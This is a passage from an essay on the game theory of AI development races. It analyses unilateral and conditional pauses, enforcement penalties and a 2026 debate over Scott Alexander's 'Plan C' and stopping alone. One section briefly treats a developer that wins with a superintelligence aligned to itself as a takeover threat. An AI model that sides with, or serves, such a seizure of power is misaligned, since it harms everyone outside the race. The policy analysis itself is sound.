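To be worthwhile within the year, a six-week pause needs at least a 13 percent chance that the rival will follow. A three-month pause needs 33 percent, and a six-month pause needs certainty. In a three-year race, a three-month pause needs only 9 percent. These figures assume that A can catch up, so a developer that expects a small lead to become permanent would need a much higher chance that the rival will follow.

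Anthropic's six-week delay in November is the obvious example, but the passage StanislavKrym quotes presents it as a matter of the company's own standards for alignment and security. The passage contains no invitation for rivals to do the same and no statement of what Anthropic would do if they did. Anthropic could, for example, have offered to delay a further six weeks if OpenAI or Google matched the first six. It would have lost no more time if nobody responded, and a rival would have found it much harder to say that it didn't know how to help.

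### What remains in a prisoner's dilemma

If T is 5, evidence of A's good intentions won't stop B from racing. But mutual restraint is still worth 2 more to each developer than mutual racing, so Rawls's duty to help establish a just arrangement still applies. A developer can afford to spend just as much on it, but the money has to go toward enforcement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer should say which penalties it would accept if they applied to everyone. It should still accept inspection, because undetected racing can't be punished. Predicting that others will race does less direct harm than in an assurance game, since B races whatever it expects A to do, but it may discourage legislators from acting. A first step toward restraint, taken alone, is usually wasted unless rivals can later retaliate against one another or the step helps to pass a law.

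Opposing enforcement becomes much harder to defend. A developer that publicly blames a prisoner's dilemma for its racing, while lobbying against any penalty for racing, is helping to preserve the incentives it complains about. It may have honest objections to a particular bill, but then it owes an explanation of what bill it would support.

In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) assumes that breaking an agreement on superintelligence could bring a tremendous advantage. He wants a public agreement, made in advance, to punish any defector by more than the defector gains. In the simple game, where racing alone brings 1 more than mutual restraint, the penalty has to exceed 1, or 2 if inspectors catch only half of all defections.

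A developer that has already won with a superintelligence may be impossible to punish. Manheim makes the unusual suggestion that the agreement also include guidance for the future AI system on how to remedy the defection that created it. This might work if the system turned out to be roughly aligned with human values in general, but not if the defector had aligned the system with itself. A company that expected to do so would not be very afraid of the threat. Penalties that take effect well before anyone wins are more likely to deter defection.

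### The autumn debate about stopping alone

Some people think that a developer should skip these preliminaries and stop. The essayist Scott Alexander attacked this view in *Against SURA* (October 31, 2026), naming it after its two demands, "stop unilaterally" and "raise awareness." As he describes it, the view requires safety-minded companies to stop, safety-minded employees to quit even if they work on alignment, and safety-minded countries to ban or heavily restrict AI progress, in each case whether or not they expect others to keep racing.

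Alexander would most like a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, which he calls Plan A. His fallback, Plan C, is for the safety-minded companies to agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't share their concern. They would use the time for alignment research with AI systems on the brink of superintelligence and then, just before their competitor caught up, release one they hoped was aligned. A safety-minded company that stopped today would lose this chance, and Alexander thinks it would do little or nothing to bring about a global pause.

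He assumes two games at once. The safety-minded companies are in an assurance game with each other, because each would pause if the others did. Their other rivals race whatever happens, as in a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock, so stopping alone brings only the sucker's payoff, S.

Plan C looks a lot like Regan's principle, since the willing do the best they can together, given what the unwilling do. But Regan's cooperators have to find out who is unwilling. A company that cares little about safety might still prefer a slower and cheaper race, and one that looks reckless may be afraid of falling behind. If the safety-minded companies mistake such rivals for unwilling ones, they will race against companies that would have joined them.

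The fallback also provides only as much time as the developer's lead allows. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to use. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If both are right, Plan C would supply a tiny part of the time needed. Alexander's partial answer is that researchers could get far more done in that month than in a month today, because they would be studying, and working with, much more advanced systems. Nobody knows how much more they would get done.

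The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sided with Alexander in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that a lead and some market power allow a company to pay for safety, and that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years. If the danger is that low, racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, so Decker is in effect assuming a prisoner's dilemma for now, or even a deadlock. (The company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says this had no influence on his views.) His timetable supports delaying a pause, but not delaying inspection and agreed conditions, which may take years to arrange.

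In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replied that Alexander had picked the weakest version of his opponents' idea. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition as others join. It moves people to alignment and product work rather than firing them. If others don't join, the company resumes training.

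This is a limited first step in an assurance game. Irving thinks rivals might follow, and if they have prisoner's-dilemma preferences instead, the company loses some months but not the whole race. Decker's objection that companies would catch up still applies, but only for the length of the experiment. Decker also objects that a pause would be permanent because we will never know that we have solved alignment. That objection doesn't apply to Irving's version, which can end without anyone solving alignment.

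Irving also disputes the idea that a company would find it easier to promise a pause *if* others pause than simply to pause. The promise commits the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted using game theory, and companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on stated conditions. If a rival postpones a model by two months and says nothing about its research, for example, an executive who would rather not slow down can find a reason to say that the rival hasn't paused.

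His own plan has the same difficulty, because the company has to judge whether others have followed before it resumes. But when the evidence is unclear, a company that has promised to pause if others do will keep racing, while one that has already paused will stay paused a little longer. Setting the test and the date beforehand would help. For example, the company could commit to resuming after three months unless an outside auditor confirms that at least two competitors have suspended their largest training runs.

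Lifland proposes something similar for the United States. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This plan also rests on the assumptions that the rival may be in an assurance game and that moving first is the way to find out.

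Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may never come and so the world should also prepare a fallback. But he doubts that campaigning for companies to stop does the fallback much damage, and he thinks reasonable versions of the campaign probably help both plans, although he isn't sure. That seems plausible, because a company has a stronger reason to pause if its staff are ready to quit than if they have decided to stay whatever happens.

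Mowshowitz's underlying argument, though, is moral rather than strategic. He thinks that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. Anyone who followed this rule would act like a player in a harmony game, who holds back whatever rivals do. But that player holds back out of self-interest, whereas Mowshowitz's reason for stopping would apply even if stopping ruined the company.

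Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the kind of reasoning behind Plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) reduces it to the claim that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He wants people to act instead in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and he sees this as the lesson of Alexander's own earlier essays. He suspects that in most conflicts both sides have about equally good grounds for believing they are right.

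If every developer believes that its own victory would make the world safer, an assurance game can become a prisoner's dilemma in which they all race with a clear conscience. Anthropic's "race to the top" might lead it to believe this about itself.

Alexander replies that he favors bargaining first and refuses to surrender only when bargaining fails. A rule of seeking a mutual pause, and falling back on keeping the lead if that fails, sounds much better under Buterin's test than "we are the good guys." If every developer followed this rule and could see that the others did too, they would all pause. But if they couldn't see this, they might all conclude that bargaining had failed and race, even though each was following the rule perfectly, like Whiff and Poof. So the test doesn't refute Plan C, but it shows that sincere people following Plan C need the same assurance as everyone else.

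The same reply compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes the reply and offers other comparisons. In one, the government of Mexico learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A citizen militia is also arming, and plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the militia or arrest its members? In another, a third country stockpiles nuclear weapons to get ahead of a rival, in a world where firing more than a hundred of them would kill everyone.

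Alexander's comparisons put us in the position of a player for whom S is the worst payoff, while Pace's puts us in the position of the people both players endanger. For them, it hardly matters whether the militias are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Pace's comparison is an improvement because most people are in that position. But a government that can arrest both militias doesn't need a fallback, and Alexander meant Plan C for a world in which nobody can stop the first militia. Pace's comparison is therefore a better guide to how governments should deal with a company than to how the company should act if governments don't intervene.

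### People outside the race

Several billion people are at risk from the race and take no part in it. They haven't agreed to restrain themselves in return for a developer's restraint, and most have nothing to restrain. A developer's duty not to impose a grave risk on them therefore can't depend on reciprocity, just as a driver's duty not to run over pedestrians doesn't depend on whether other drivers keep to the speed limit. Lack of assurance may excuse a developer from a duty to its rivals, but not from its duty to these people.

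The best argument on the other side is that rivals' racing changes what the duty requires without cancelling it. Suppose that if A stops, B will win, and B's system will carry a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. If A races, each has an even chance of winning, and A's system carries a risk of only 10 percent. But competition makes B hurry, which raises the risk from B's system to 24 percent. The overall risk is then 17 percent. A's racing makes everyone outside the race 3 percentage points safer, so they seem to have no reason to want A to stop. If A cared about them, it might even have a duty to race. On this view, outsiders can demand that a developer leave them no worse off than they would be without it, and whether racing meets that demand depends on what its rivals are doing.

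The argument depends on the 24 percent, which A had to guess. If A's racing pushes the risk from B's system to 32 percent instead, the overall risk is 21 percent and A has made everyone less safe. A stands to earn a fortune if it guesses low, and B may be making the same guess about A. Even if A is right, it is now one of two companies that might kill people who never agreed to the exchange, and lowering the total risk doesn't entitle A to choose the risk for them. A surgeon who is better than the alternative still needs the patient's consent. At most, the argument justifies racing that lowers the risk, by a developer that publishes its estimate, lets outsiders check it, asks governments to restrain it along with its rivals, and stops if the estimate shows that its racing raises the risk.
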